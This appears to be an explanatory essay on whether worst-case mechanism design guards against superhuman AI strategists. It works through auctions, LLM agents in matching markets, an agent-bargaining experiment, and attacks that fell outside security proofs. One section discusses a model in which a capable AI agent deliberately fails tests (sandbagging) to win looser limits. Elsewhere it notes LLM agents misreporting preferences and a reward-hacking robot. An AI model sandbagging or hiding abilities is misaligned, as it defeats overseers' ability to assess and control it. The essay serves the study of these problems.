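# Whether worst-case mechanism design protects against superhuman AI strategists

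## What a worst-case guarantee is

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that writes rules for auctions, markets and matching systems so that participants who pursue their own interests still produce a good outcome. School districts use its results to assign pupils to schools, and governments use them to sell radio spectrum. Much of the classical theory assumes that the designer knows a great deal about the participants, including what each believes about the others. Worst-case mechanism design assumes much less and looks for rules whose guarantees hold whatever the participants believe and however well they reason. Such guarantees may suit a market in which some participants are AI systems that out-think the people who wrote the rules, depending on what the guarantees cover. A small auction illustrates most of this.

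### A second-price auction with three bidders

A seller is auctioning a painting she has no use for. Ana values it at 10, Ben at 8 and Cleo at 3. Each writes down a single number as a bid and seals it in an envelope. The highest bidder gets the painting and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Ana wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

These rules are a mechanism, which turns the participants' actions, here the bids, into an outcome and payments. The strategy space is the list of actions that the designer's model allows each participant, which here is to bid any number from zero upwards and nothing else. The bidders have private values, which *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll 2018), a survey of the field, defines as the case in which each participant knows her own preferences exactly. Nothing Ben might learn about Ana would therefore change what the painting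 is worth to him. Ben's beliefs are the probabilities he attaches to the others' values and bids, and to what they believe about him. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains that the mechanism achieves. The painting can yield at most 10, in Ana's hands, so a sale to Ana is 100% efficient, a sale to Ben 80% and a sale to Cleo 30%. The price does not affect efficiency because it only moves money from buyer to seller.

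In lecture slides for a course at the College of William & Mary, Parman (2017) splits the question of whether Ben should write down 8 into six cases. Ben bids too high or too low, and the highest rival bid is above both his bid and his value, between them, or below both. The results below use an overbid of 11 and an underbid of 6.

| Ben's bid | Best rival bid | Ben's result | His result had he bid 8 |
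|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 12 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 |
| 11 | 10 | wins, pays 10, loses 2 | loses, gains 0 |
| 11 | 5 | wins, pays 5, gains 3 | wins, pays 5, gains 3 |
| 6 | 10 | loses, gains 0 | loses, gains 0 |
| 6 | 7 | loses, gains 0 | wins, pays 7, gains 1 |
| 6 | 5 | wins, pays 5, gains 3 | wins, pays 5, gains 3 |

The false bid never does better than a bid of 8, and it does worse whenever the highest rival bid falls between the two. This is because Ben's bid decides whether he wins, but the highest rival bid sets the price. In effect he faces a take-it-or-leave-it price, and by bidding 8, he accepts exactly the prices that leave him a gain. He doesn't need to forecast the rival bids, and he couldn't improve on 8 even if he opened the other envelopes before sealing his own. Economists call a strategy of this kind dominant, and they call a mechanism strategy-proof if telling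 the truth is dominant for everyone. A stricter property, obvious strategy-proofness, addresses whether bidders can see that telling the truth is dominant.

*On the Complexity of Determinations* puts a number on this.

The 2026 paper uses a measure called strategic depth, the number of decisions at which a player's best move depends on what the others will do. A player who errs at each such decision with probability *p* makes *d* of them without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)^*d*, which is about 59% for an error rate of 10% and a depth of five. A dominant strategy reduces the depth to zero, so a player prone to these errors does as well as one who never makes them.

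The designer's promise needs one more assumption, though. Suppose Ben bids 20 and the two others, expecting this, bid 0. Ben gets the painting for nothing, and nobody can gain by changing only their own bid, since Ana would have to pay 20 to win. The sale is only 80% efficient. To rule this out, the designer has to make an assumption about behaviour, namely that participants avoid any bid that never does better than some other bid and sometimes does worse. This assumes little about Ben's intelligence.

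### The same bidders in a first-price auction

Suppose one rule changes, so that the winner pays her own bid. Ben can no longer gain anything by bidding 8, so he has to bid less. How much less depends on what he expects his rivals to bid. He should bid slightly above 5 if he is sure that the best rival bid is 5, and slightly above 7 if he is sure that it is 7.

Careful thought does not settle what to bid. In *Rationalizable Bidding in First-Price Auctions*, Battigalli and Siniscalchi (2000) asked how far bidders can narrow down their bids by reasoning alone, without assuming that they guess each other's plans correctly. In their simplest case, there are two bidders, and each bidder's value is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range, which we can set at 0 to 10 for Ben and Ana. In the standard equilibrium, each bidder's plan is the best reply to the other's, and both bid half their value,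 so Ben, whose value is 8, bids 4.

The reasoning goes in rounds:

1. No sensible bidder bids her full value or more, so Ben bids below 8.
2. The worst Ben can fear is that Ana bids almost her full value. Even then a bid of 4 wins four times in ten and earns him 4 when it does, or 1.6 on average. A bid above 6.4 would earn less than 1.6 even if it were certain to win, so he can discard it.
3. Ana's bids obey the same kind of limit, which makes Ben's worst fear a little milder and brings his ceiling down to about 6.2.

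Further rounds of reasoning hardly change the upper limit on Ben's bids. He can always find a consistent belief to justify any bid from just above 0 up to at least 4.8. Ana can justify any positive bid below her equilibrium bid of 5. If she bids 3.5 and he bids 4, neither has made a mistake in reasoning, but Ben gets the painting even though Ana values it more. Battigalli and Siniscalchi point out that in a second-price auction with private values, the analogous assumptions leave each bidder with only one bid, her value.

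The depth of the rivals' reasoning matters too. *Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) uses a model in which a level-0 bidder does not think strategically and might, for instance, bid at random. A level-1 bidder plays the best reply to level 0, a level-2 bidder the best reply to level 1, and so on. Experiments suggest that most people are at levels 1 and 2. When all values are equally likely, the best reply to random bids happens to be the equilibrium bid, but with other distributions the two can differ. Suppose high values are likelier, so that the chance of a value below *v* is (*v*/10)². A level-1 Ben still bids 4, a level-2 Ben bids 5, and the equilibrium bid is about 5.3. A participant who can tell which kind of opponent it faces can exploit these departures from equilibrium. In the second-price auction, Crawford and Iriberri find that a level-1 bidder with a private value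 always bids truthfully, as in equilibrium.

Theorists grade mechanisms by how much the case for honesty takes for granted:

- Bayesian incentive compatibility: truth-telling maximises a participant's expected payoff, given her beliefs, when the others tell the truth.
- Ex post incentive compatibility: truth-telling does at least as well as any lie whatever information the others hold, provided they report it truthfully.
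- Dominant-strategy incentive compatibility, or strategy-proofness: truth-telling does at least as well as any lie whatever the others report.

With private values, the second and third coincide. The first is much weaker. For example, a broker might promise to bid half of whatever value a client reports. In the two-bidder auction with equally likely values, the client does best to report honestly if the rival uses the same broker and is honest too. If the rival behaves differently or the odds change, honesty may cost the client money.

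### Guarantees over beliefs and over reasoning levels

Carroll describes an auction that shows how badly things can go when a designer relies on beliefs. Two buyers have values between 0 and 1. With probability one half the values are independent, and with probability one half they are identical; neither buyer knows which. The seller sells the object to the higher bidder at her full bid, and makes both buyers accept a side bet in which each pays the seller 1 if the two bids differ and receives 1 if they match. An honest buyer wins the bet half the time, so it costs her nothing on average, but a buyer who bids below her value is almost certain to lose it. Both buyers therefore bid their true values, and the seller keeps the entire gain from the sale.

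If one buyer thinks the chance of identical values is 40% instead of 50%, the bet costs her 0.2 on average, and she declines to take part. If she instead learns her rival's value, she reports that number rather than her own, collects 1 from the bet, and comes out ahead on average whatever the two values are. Neither change would affect any bid in a second-price auction. Carroll notes that nobody proposed the side-bet scheme for real use; the theorists who devised it were commenting on their own modelling methods.

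In 1987, the economist Robert Wilson made the general complaint that theory assumes too much common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Wilson accepted that assumption for the rules of trade, but not for one bidder's probability estimates about another. "Only by repeated weakening of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality," he wrote. *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2012) starts from this passage. Economists call Wilson's view the Wilson doctrine, and most read it as a demand for rules that do not depend on details the designer cannot know.

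Bergemann and Morris turn the complaint into a procedure in which the designer first writes the hidden assumptions about beliefs into the model and then weakens them. In their sense, a participant's type covers her preferences and her beliefs, including her beliefs about other people's beliefs. The larger the set of types the designer admits, the less common knowledge the design relies on. A mechanism is fully robust to beliefs if it works for every such set. In an earlier paper, *Robust mechanism design*, they asked when this requirement is equivalent to ex post incentive compatibility. It is when the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of preferences, or when the designer can use money payments without restriction. With private values, ex post incentive compatibility is the same as strategy-proofness, so in these settings full robustness to beliefs requires strategy-proofness.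 Robustness and ex post incentive compatibility are not always equivalent in other settings, for instance in some where payments have to balance.

Robustness to how far ahead participants reason is a separate requirement. Carroll distinguishes uncertainty about the environment, such as what participants believe, from uncertainty about how they will behave. A designer worried about behaviour might assume only that participants avoid dominated strategies, and require a good outcome whichever of the remaining strategies they choose. The guarantee then holds however many steps ahead they reason.

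*Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (Rubbini, 2023) finds that designers gain little freedom by dropping the assumption of perfect reasoning, even though shallow thinkers may accept rules that deep thinkers would exploit. If every way of playing that the model predicts must lead to the same intended outcome, Bayesian incentive compatibility remains necessary under a broad class of imperfect-reasoning models, including level-k. The models that escape this requirement let participants overlook that they could profit by imitating someone with different preferences, an oversight that is unsafe to rely on when a participant is cleverer than the designer.

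A worst-case guarantee holds for every belief, reasoning level or opponent in a stated class. For the second-price auction, that class is unusually large. It includes all beliefs and all depths of reasoning for bidders who avoid dominated bids, but it assumes that bidders act only by submitting bids.

### Two ways to be a better strategist

A superhuman strategist is a participant that finds profitable strategies that the designers and the other participants would not have found. Speed alone does not make a participant superhuman in this sense. A program that buys on one exchange a microsecond after the price moves on another may earn a great deal, but it follows a rule that anyone could write down. A system that takes a week to produce a bidding plan nobody had thought of is a superhuman strategist.

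Such a strategist could be superior by choosing better among the actions in the model. This helps in the first-price auction, where a bidder who predicts Ana's bid more accurately than Ben can will win more often and pay less. It gives no advantage in the second-price auction, because anyone who values the painting at 8 can do no better than to bid 8.

The other way is to find actions that the model lacks. Suppose Ana discovers that a malformed message makes the auction software drop a rival's bid. She drops Ben's, bids her true value of 10 and pays Cleo's bid of 3, for a gain of 7 instead of 2. She could lower the price just as far by paying Ben to bid zero, as members of a bidding ring do. If Ben finds the flaw first, he drops Ana's bid and takes the painting for 3, and efficiency falls to 80%. The dominance argument is still correct, because neither of them could have done better with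 a different bid. They profited by dropping a rival's bid, an action the model doesn't include. An omitted channel is a way of affecting the outcome that exists in the real system but not in the designer's model.

Some omitted channels do more harm than others. The model also leaves out the possibility that Ben opens the other bidders' envelopes. Doing so earns him nothing in a one-off second-price auction, but in a first-price auction it lets him work out exactly what to bid.

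Some worst-case guarantees do cover actions the designer failed to list. In Carroll's model, an employer knows only some of the actions a worker can take and wants the best guaranteed profit whatever the others may be. The best contract pays the worker a fixed share of output. Suppose the share is half, and one known action produces 10 on average at a cost of 2 to the worker. That action leaves the worker 3, so he will prefer an unknown action only if it pays him at least 3. Output must then average at least 6, and the employer keeps at least 3 on average. Unlike the auction's guarantee, this one covers actions nobody has thought of, but only insofar as they work through real output. It does not cover a worker who finds a way to falsify the output records.

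Carroll notes that the designer usually assumes, implicitly, that participants interact only through the mechanism. A deployed system is the running mechanism together with its software, network, operators, participants and surrounding law. It gives participants many other ways to interact. A proof can cover every belief and every depth of reasoning about the actions on the designer's list, but how much protection does it give when a participant is better than the designer at finding actions that are not on the list?

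## The case that worst-case guarantees neutralise superior intelligence

Optimists about worst-case design reply that the proof already gives most of the protection a market needs. A clever bidder spends much of its effort predicting other bidders, and under the right rules those predictions give it no advantage.

The painting auctions show how much prediction can be worth. Suppose Ben values the painting at 8 and has one rival, Ana, whose value is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 10. In the first-price auction, Ana bids half her value. If Ben knows only this, his best bid is 4. He wins eight times in ten and gains 4 each time, or 3.2 on average. With a perfect forecast of Ana's bid, he bids slightly more than she does and always wins. He then pays 2.5 on average and gains 5.5, which is 2.3 more than without the forecast. Ana never wins, even when she values the painting more than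 Ben does.

In the second-price auction, Ana bids her full value, and Ben bids 8 and again gains 3.2 on average. With the perfect forecast he still gains 3.2, since 8 was already his best bid.

The same rules protect Ben if he is an ordinary bidder facing a superhuman rival. Suppose Ana stays at home and Cleo, who values the painting at 3, knows exactly what Ben will bid. She can bid 7.9 and make him pay 7.9 instead of 3. He pays more, but he has no reason to regret bidding honestly, since no other bid would have won him the painting for less. Cleo also gains nothing in a single auction, unless she benefits from Ben having less money.

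### From all beliefs to dominant strategies

Where the 2005 theorem of Bergemann and Morris applies and values are private, a mechanism that works for all beliefs must be strategy-proof. A designer therefore has little room to get this protection from a weaker condition.

Suppose a mechanism fails for just one combination, so that Ben, with a value of 8, would gain by claiming 6 when Ana's value is 7. If Ben is certain that Ana's value is 7, he will lie, so the mechanism fails for that belief. Conversely, if honesty is best against every combination, it is also best on average, whatever odds Ben attaches to them.

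This reasoning assumes that the mechanism treats Ben the same whether he is certain or guessing. It may treat him differently if the designer would accept more than one outcome. Carroll adapts an example from Bergemann and Morris in which a planner chooses among six outcomes for two people, here called Ruth and Sam. For some combinations of their preferences, either of two outcomes is acceptable. No strategy-proof mechanism always delivers an acceptable outcome, but a simple procedure does. The planner sorts the outcomes into three pairs, Ruth picks a pair, and Sam picks one outcome from it.

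Ruth's best pair can depend on what she thinks Sam prefers. She gets a payoff of 2 if she guesses right and −1 if she guesses wrong. The planner is satisfied either way, so the procedure is robust to beliefs, but better forecasters still earn more on average. Ruth expects 0.8 if she is 60% sure of Sam's preferences, and always gets 2 if she can predict them perfectly.

The theorem's conditions therefore matter a good deal for this view. Robustness to beliefs protects the designer's goal, but protection from better forecasters comes from strategy-proofness, and the two properties are sure to go together only where those conditions hold. An ordinary auction meets them, but a partnership that must divide its assets so that the members' payments sum to zero may not. Carroll calls the sufficient conditions that Bergemann and Morris give "fairly restrictive".

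### Whether AI participants behave as the theory assumes

A proof that honesty is the best strategy helps only participants who act on it, and people often don't. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2015), David Parkes and Michael Wellman argued that mechanism design may describe AI systems better than it describes humans if AI researchers come close to building agents that pursue given goals rationally. Economists have long assumed something similar about people, with less justification. Parkes and Wellman reasoned that designers could then use rules quite unlike the ones they write for people. A cleverer participant would be easier to design for, because designers could rely on it to find the dominant strategy.

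Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, put large language models into small matching markets, which allocate places without money. Five applicants competed for five places, described as jobs, high schools or nurseries. A model played each applicant and submitted a ranking, honest or not. It knew everyone's true preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study used five sets of preferences and ran each combination of model, market description, mechanism and preference set 100 times.

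The experiment compared five mechanisms:

- Deferred acceptance: applicants apply down their lists, and each school provisionally holds the best applicant so far, dropping that applicant if a better one applies.
- Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: the procedure runs again after removing applications that displaced somebody else without winning the applicant a place.
- Boston: applicants apply down their lists, but every acceptance is final.
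- Random serial dictatorship: applicants choose in random order from whatever is left.
- Top trading cycles: applicants swap the priorities that schools have given them.

The Boston mechanism rewards lying in an obvious way. Suppose Ben prefers school X to school Y, but X will take Ana instead of him. He lists X first and X rejects him. By then Y has permanently accepted Cleo, who listed it first, even though it prefers Ben. He would have got into Y by falsely listing it first. Under deferred acceptance, Y accepts Cleo only provisionally and drops her when Ben applies, so he loses nothing by listing X first.

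| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for applicants | Honest rankings by the models | Honest rankings by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | By far the lowest | Widespread misreporting |

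The figures for deferred acceptance and its adjusted version are averages over two sets of preferences. An earlier experiment gave people the same preferences and instructions. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so they are a rougher comparison.

Under deferred acceptance, the models were far more honest than people, as Parkes and Wellman's work would suggest. Under the Boston mechanism, they lied often, and the liars often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where a profitable lie exists for some preferences but is hard to find, many of the lies backfired. Some of the 87% honesty there may therefore reflect the models' limits, in which case a better strategist would lie more, whereas greater skill gives no reason to lie when honesty is a dominant strategy.

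Top trading cycles is awkward for the theory because it is strategy-proof, yet Gemini was less honest under it than under the adjusted mechanism, which isn't. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that the procedure may be too complicated for the models to follow, in which case more capable models should do better. The evidence is also limited because neither model is a superhuman strategist, and because GPT was less honest when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the rules were identical. Both models mentioned mechanisms and dominant strategies by name unprompted, so they may have been recalling textbook advice, and an unfamiliar strategy-proof rule might produce less honesty.

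The same experiment included markets with no central mechanism, in which applicants and employers (or schools) negotiated in ordinary language for up to 30 rounds. A match is stable if no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting. When the researchers paired negotiators at random, the rate never exceeded 60%. When applicants chose whom to approach, the rate was usually higher and reached 99% or 100% in a few settings, but it varied widely.

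### What stronger agents gain without such rules

If rules of this kind neutralise skill, then skill should give an advantage where they are absent. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some direct evidence. In December 2025 the company, which makes the Claude models, set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what prices. An AI agent then did all the haggling over the office messaging system, and the employees could not step in. Afterwards they met to exchange the real goods.

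Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals from one of the all-Opus markets were carried out, and there were 186 of them, worth just over $4,000 in total.

In the mixed markets, employees with Opus completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku. Across all four markets, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average and paid $2.45 less when buying. These gaps are sizeable given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though that comparison doesn't control for which items were sold.

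The employees with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, employees rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's deals 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

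Haggling has no dominant strategy, so the theory would predict a gap of this sort. The experiment did not test a remedy. According to Carroll, the best strategy-proof rule for two-party trade in one standard model is a posted price, which each side can only accept or refuse. If a third party had set a price of $50 for the bike, both agents would have had a simple best answer, and Opus could not have got a better price than Haiku. Some worthwhile sales would have failed, because $50 would sometimes be too much for the buyer or too little for the seller.

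A few dollars per item is small compared with what is possible in theory. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao, Schneider and colleagues (2018) studied a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer. The buyer uses a common type of learning algorithm that tracks how well each option would have done so far and nearly always picks one at or near the top. They proved that a seller who knows this can collect revenue arbitrarily close to the items' full value to the buyer.

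In a simplified case, the buyer chooses each day whether to join the sale or stay out, and he learns the price only after joining. The seller gives the item away for 100 days and then charges 20 for the next 100. If the buyer values the item at 10, joining has a score of 1,000 by the end of the free period. The score then falls by 10 a day, but he keeps joining until day 200 because it stays above zero, the score for staying out. By then he has paid 2,000 for 200 items that are worth 2,000 to him. A buyer who values the item at 2 gives up after only about 12 days of paying and also ends with roughly no net gain, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the buyer values the item.

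If the buyer instead names a maximum price each day and pays the seller's price only when it is no higher than that maximum, the outcome changes. For the buyer with a value of 10, a maximum of 10 does at least as well as any other every day, so its running score is never lower than any other's. He stops buying almost as soon as the price reaches 20 and keeps nearly all of the 1,000.

A better algorithm can also protect the buyer. Braverman and colleagues constructed one that leaves the seller with no better strategy than posting the best fixed price every day. But changing the rules protects even a buyer with a crude algorithm, as long as something makes the seller follow them.

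### When abilities and aims are hidden

In all these cases the designer knows what each participant is able to do. With an AI system, the designer may not know the system's abilities or aims. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, ask what rules can achieve then. Their designer needs the agent to be honest about what it is and then to act as instructed. The rules also have to deter an agent from combining lying with disobeying, such as by pretending to be weak and then using the strength it has hidden.

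The argument relies on the assumption that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. A strong model can fail a hard test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak model can't pass it. What the designer can achieve then depends on whether stronger agents have better or worse aims.

In an invented example, a purchasing agent has a spending limit, and the right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but always wants to exceed it by a fixed sum, and the damage it does grows with the square of its error. If it wants to overspend by $400, the best limit is $600, because that limit binds whenever the right amount is above $200, and the right amount averages $600 in those cases. In general, the best limit is $1,000 minus the amount the agent wants to overspend, or the most the agent can spend if that is lower.

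Suppose a weak agent, which can handle purchases of up to $800, overspends by $400, and a strong agent, which can handle any purchase, overspends by $100. The ideal limits are $600 for the weak agent and $900 for the strong one. The strong agent has no reason to fail its tests, since failing would lower its limit, and the weak agent can't pass them, so the designer does as well as if she knew everything about both.

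With the habits reversed, the strong agent overspends by $400 and the weak one by $100. The ideal limits are then $600 for the strong agent and $800 for the weak one, which is the most it can handle. But the strong agent will deliberately fail its tests to get the looser limit. If the two are equally likely, the designer can do no better than a single limit of about $710 for both, so testing doesn't help her.

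Bergemann and colleagues prove in general that testing does as well as full knowledge exactly when the ideal limit never falls as ability rises. If stronger agents always have worse aims, testing never beats a common limit. This is a problem for a designer whose main fear is a system both more capable and worse disposed than the others.

Their result also requires the designer to know more than she would need to for a second-price auction. She has to know how agents' aims vary with ability and how likely each kind of agent is. The general framework also assumes that she knows the full set of possible actions, though not which of them a given agent can perform. Honesty is an equilibrium under the resulting rules, but there may be others. Their paper leaves to future work the case in which the rules must also be robust to what agents can do and to what they know about the world or each other.

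### What the theorems quantify over

Strategy-proofness in the second-price auction comes down to one inequality. Let *v* be a bidder's value, *b* any bid she could make, *r* the list of her rivals' bids, and *U* her gain. Then

*U*(*v*, *r*) ≥ *U*(*b*, *r*) for every *v*, every *b* and every *r*.

A rival's intelligence enters only through *r*, and the inequality holds whether a superhuman strategist chose those numbers or they were picked at random. But the notation covers only *b*, which is one non-negative number, and *r*, which is one such number for each rival, so it leaves out anything else that anyone might do.

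The other theorems have their own ranges:

- For deferred acceptance, the inequality covers every list that the other participants might submit, but only for the side that makes the applications. No mechanism that always produces stable matches is strategy-proof for both sides.
- Bergemann and Morris's theorem covers every set of beliefs, but the possible preferences and outcomes are fixed in advance, and everyone knows the rules.
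- The spending-limit result covers every level of ability in a stated range, given a known link between ability and aims.

Strategy-proofness also covers only one participant's change at a time. Ben's bid of 8 is compared with his other possible bids while Ana's and Cleo's bids stay fixed, which does not rule out that Ben and Ana could gain by changing their bids together.

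## The case that the danger lies outside the model

Critics of worst-case design accept the proof that honest bidding is dominant, but object that it compares a bid only with other bids, while a participant in a real auction can do much more than bid. A superhuman strategist that can't gain from a cleverer bid can put its effort into those other actions.

### The larger game

Let *S* be the set of bids that the model allows, and let *T* be the set of things a participant can actually do. *T* contains every bid in *S* and usually a good deal more. The dominance inequality compares an honest bid only with other bids in *S*, against rivals who also stay within *S*. To protect the deployed system, the designer needs, for every value *v*,

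*U*(*v*, *r*) ≥ *U*(*t*, *r*) for every *t* in *T* and every *r* made up of actions in *T*.

A mechanism that meets the wider condition also meets the narrower one, but not the other way round. The proof doesn't cover actions that are in *T* but not in *S*. These actions may be harmless or may ruin the auction, so somebody has to check them.

Two additions to the painting auction show both possibilities. Cleo stays home, so the only bidders are Ana, who values the painting at 10, and Ben, who values it at 8. There is no minimum price. If both bid honestly, Ana pays 8 and gains 2.

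Suppose first that Ana can open Ben's envelope before she seals her own. She can now make her bid depend on his, which is impossible in the model. But bidding 10 was already her best reply to any number she might find. She still gains 2, so her guarantee holds even with a channel that the model leaves out.

Ben's guarantee is a little weaker, because it assumes that Ana bids honestly after looking, as she has every reason to. Suppose his rival were instead Cleo, who values the painting at 3 and always bids just below whatever bid she reads, to make him pay more. An honest bid of 8 would then gain Ben almost nothing, while a bid of 4 would gain him about 4. The inequality doesn't cover this case because it holds the rivals' bids fixed while Ben's changes, and Cleo's bid depends on his.

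Now suppose Ana can pay 1 to make Ben's bid arrive after the deadline. She becomes the only bidder, gets the painting for nothing and gains 10 − 1 = 9. The seller receives 0 instead of 8. Bidding 10 is still Ana's best bid, but her best strategy now includes delaying Ben's bid.

Ben may find the same trick. If both of them use it, both bids arrive late and the painting goes unsold.

| | Ben only bids | Ben bids and delays Ana |
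|---|---|---|
| Ana only bids | Ana gains 2, Ben gains 0 | Ana gains 0, Ben gains 7 |
| Ana bids and delays Ben | Ana gains 9, Ben gains 0 | Each loses 1 |

Neither bidder now has a dominant strategy. Ana should pay for the delay if she thinks the chance that Ben will do so is below 7/8, and otherwise she should save her money. Forecasts of one's rivals are therefore valuable again, contrary to the optimists' main claim that a second-price auction makes them worthless. The pricing rule has not changed, but the optimists' model omitted the option to pay for a delay. In one equilibrium each bidder pays for the delay with probability 7/8, and about 77% of the time nobody gets the painting.

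### Illegal moves, missing bidders and hacks

This worry has long been part of mechanism design. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the field's founders, made it a theme of his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He argued that people have illegal strategies as well as legal ones, and that the "true game" they play includes both. He was answering economists who held that an equilibrium needs no enforcement, since nobody can gain by departing from it alone. Hurwicz replied that they had defined equilibrium using only the legal strategies.

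Hurwicz considers enforcement successful in the strong sense when every illegal strategy leaves a player worse off than some legal one. In the painting auction, Ana and Ben can each gain at most 7 more by delaying a rival than by bidding honestly, so an expected penalty above 7 would deter both. If the seller catches one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 70, for a painting worth 10. Fines also can't deter conduct that nobody has thought to forbid.

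Paul Klemperer, an Oxford economist who has advised the British government on auctions, supplied real cases to go with Hurwicz's theoretical argument. In *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002), he judged most of the auction literature to be "of second-order importance" for practical design, because it largely assumes a fixed number of bidders who act separately. In 2000, six European countries auctioned licences for third-generation mobile phones. Germany and the United Kingdom raised more than 600 euros per person, Italy 240, the Netherlands 170, Austria 100 and Switzerland 20. A fall in investors' enthusiasm for the licences during the year can't explain the Dutch result, because the Dutch auction took place between the British and German ones.

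In Switzerland the number of bidders fell from nine to four in the week before the sale, partly because the government allowed last-minute agreements to bid jointly. There were four licences and no bidder could take more than one, so the licences sold at the government's minimum price.

Klemperer's account of the 1995 takeover of Wellcome, a drugs company, is a harder case for the optimists because nobody had to bend a rule or misstate a value. A takeover battle works much like an ascending auction, in which a bidder who knows its value does best to bid up to that value. Glaxo opened at £9 billion. Zeneca was willing to offer about £10 billion if it could be sure of winning, and Roche considered £11 billion. But Wellcome was worth slightly more to Glaxo than to either of them, and bidding would have cost them tens of millions, so both stayed out and Glaxo got the company for £9 billion. The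 action missing from the model was not bidding at all, which was attractive because everyone could predict how the bidding would end.

These cases show that omitted channels can cost more than bad bidding. Ordinary executives found these channels, so the cases don't show that finding them takes a superhuman strategist. Klemperer thinks a designer with a grasp of "elementary economics" could have foreseen most of them. He also thinks design matters much less when many potential bidders can enter easily.

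The security technologist Bruce Schneier linked this danger to AI in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), where he defined a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. Unlike Hurwicz's illegal strategy, a hack follows the rules, so there may be no offence to punish. In one of Schneier's examples, a programmer rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for not setting off its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back. The programmer had modelled a collision as a signal from a front bumper, so backing into a chair fell outside the model.

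In 2021 Schneier called AI hacking of social systems a science-fiction problem, though not a stupid one. He expected finance to be the first target because its rules are already close to algorithms, and ambiguous rules to protect most other systems for a while. By November 2026 he reported seeing such hacks "more and more, especially in the past year" in *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*.

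Ambiguity seems to be a weaker defence than Schneier had expected. His *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) quotes researchers who used language models to find many weaknesses in German law, none previously recorded as far as they know. They add that courts neutralise most exploits by interpreting the law. An electronic auction usually has no judge to do this between the bid and the sale, and its software applies the rules as written, so in this respect such a market is easier to exploit than a statute.

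Schneier still expects defenders to win in the long run, since the tool that finds a loophole can also test a rule before anyone adopts it. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and then fixed them. But software companies can fix a flaw in days, while governments take years to amend a tax code, and lobbyists often block the change. How well a market can be defended will therefore depend partly on whether its weak point is in the code or in the law.

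### How attackers broke provably secure systems

Cryptographers have argued over a similar question since at least 2004. A security proof is much like a worst-case guarantee. Its author describes a protocol and defines what the adversary wants and what it can see and do. The author then assumes that some mathematical problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard, and proves that any such adversary who could break the protocol could also solve that problem. The proof covers even attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as they stay within the definition.

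*Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019) collects cases in which attackers went outside the model used in a security proof. The best documented case concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. A sender adds filler called padding to each message, along with a tag that shows whether anyone has altered it. In 2001 Hugo Krawczyk proved that the way TLS combined tags with encryption was secure, but his model left out padding. Two years later Canvel and three colleagues published an attack that exploited the padding. The attacker sends altered copies of an encrypted message and learns, for instance by timing each rejection, whether the padding or the tag was at fault. Repeating this gradually reveals parts of the original message.

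A new version of TLS in 2006 checked the tag even when the padding was wrong. This left a timing difference that people thought was too small to exploit. In 2011 Paterson and two colleagues proved the new version secure, assuming that a rejection does not reveal its cause. In 2013 AlFardan and Paterson used the timing difference to attack it. The 2011 theorem was still correct, and Paterson and his colleagues had warned about the assumption.

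Power consumption can also reveal secrets. A chip may use more power when it handles a 1 in its secret key than when it handles a 0. A common remedy is to add dummy steps so that both look alike from outside. But an attacker may then learn the key by disturbing the chip mid-calculation. If disturbing a step doesn't change the result, the step was a dummy and the digit was a 0.

Bluetooth pairing was insecure despite a security proof because the proof described a slightly different protocol. Two devices exchange points on a curve, each with an *x* and a *y* coordinate, and use them to agree on a secret key. Both then display a six-digit code, and the owner checks that the codes match. Lindell's 2009 proof computed the code from whole points, but real devices use only the *x* coordinates. In 2018 Biham and Neumann described an attacker who sits between the devices and replaces each *y* with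 0. The codes still match, and a quarter of the time both devices end up with a key of zero, which the attacker knows.

In other cases the mathematical assumption was false. One encryption scheme relied on certain equations being hard to solve. Its designers claimed at least 80 bits of security, meaning that an attack should take around 2⁸⁰ steps. Albrecht and colleagues solved the equations and recovered the secret key in 5 minutes for one proposed setting and 30 minutes for another.

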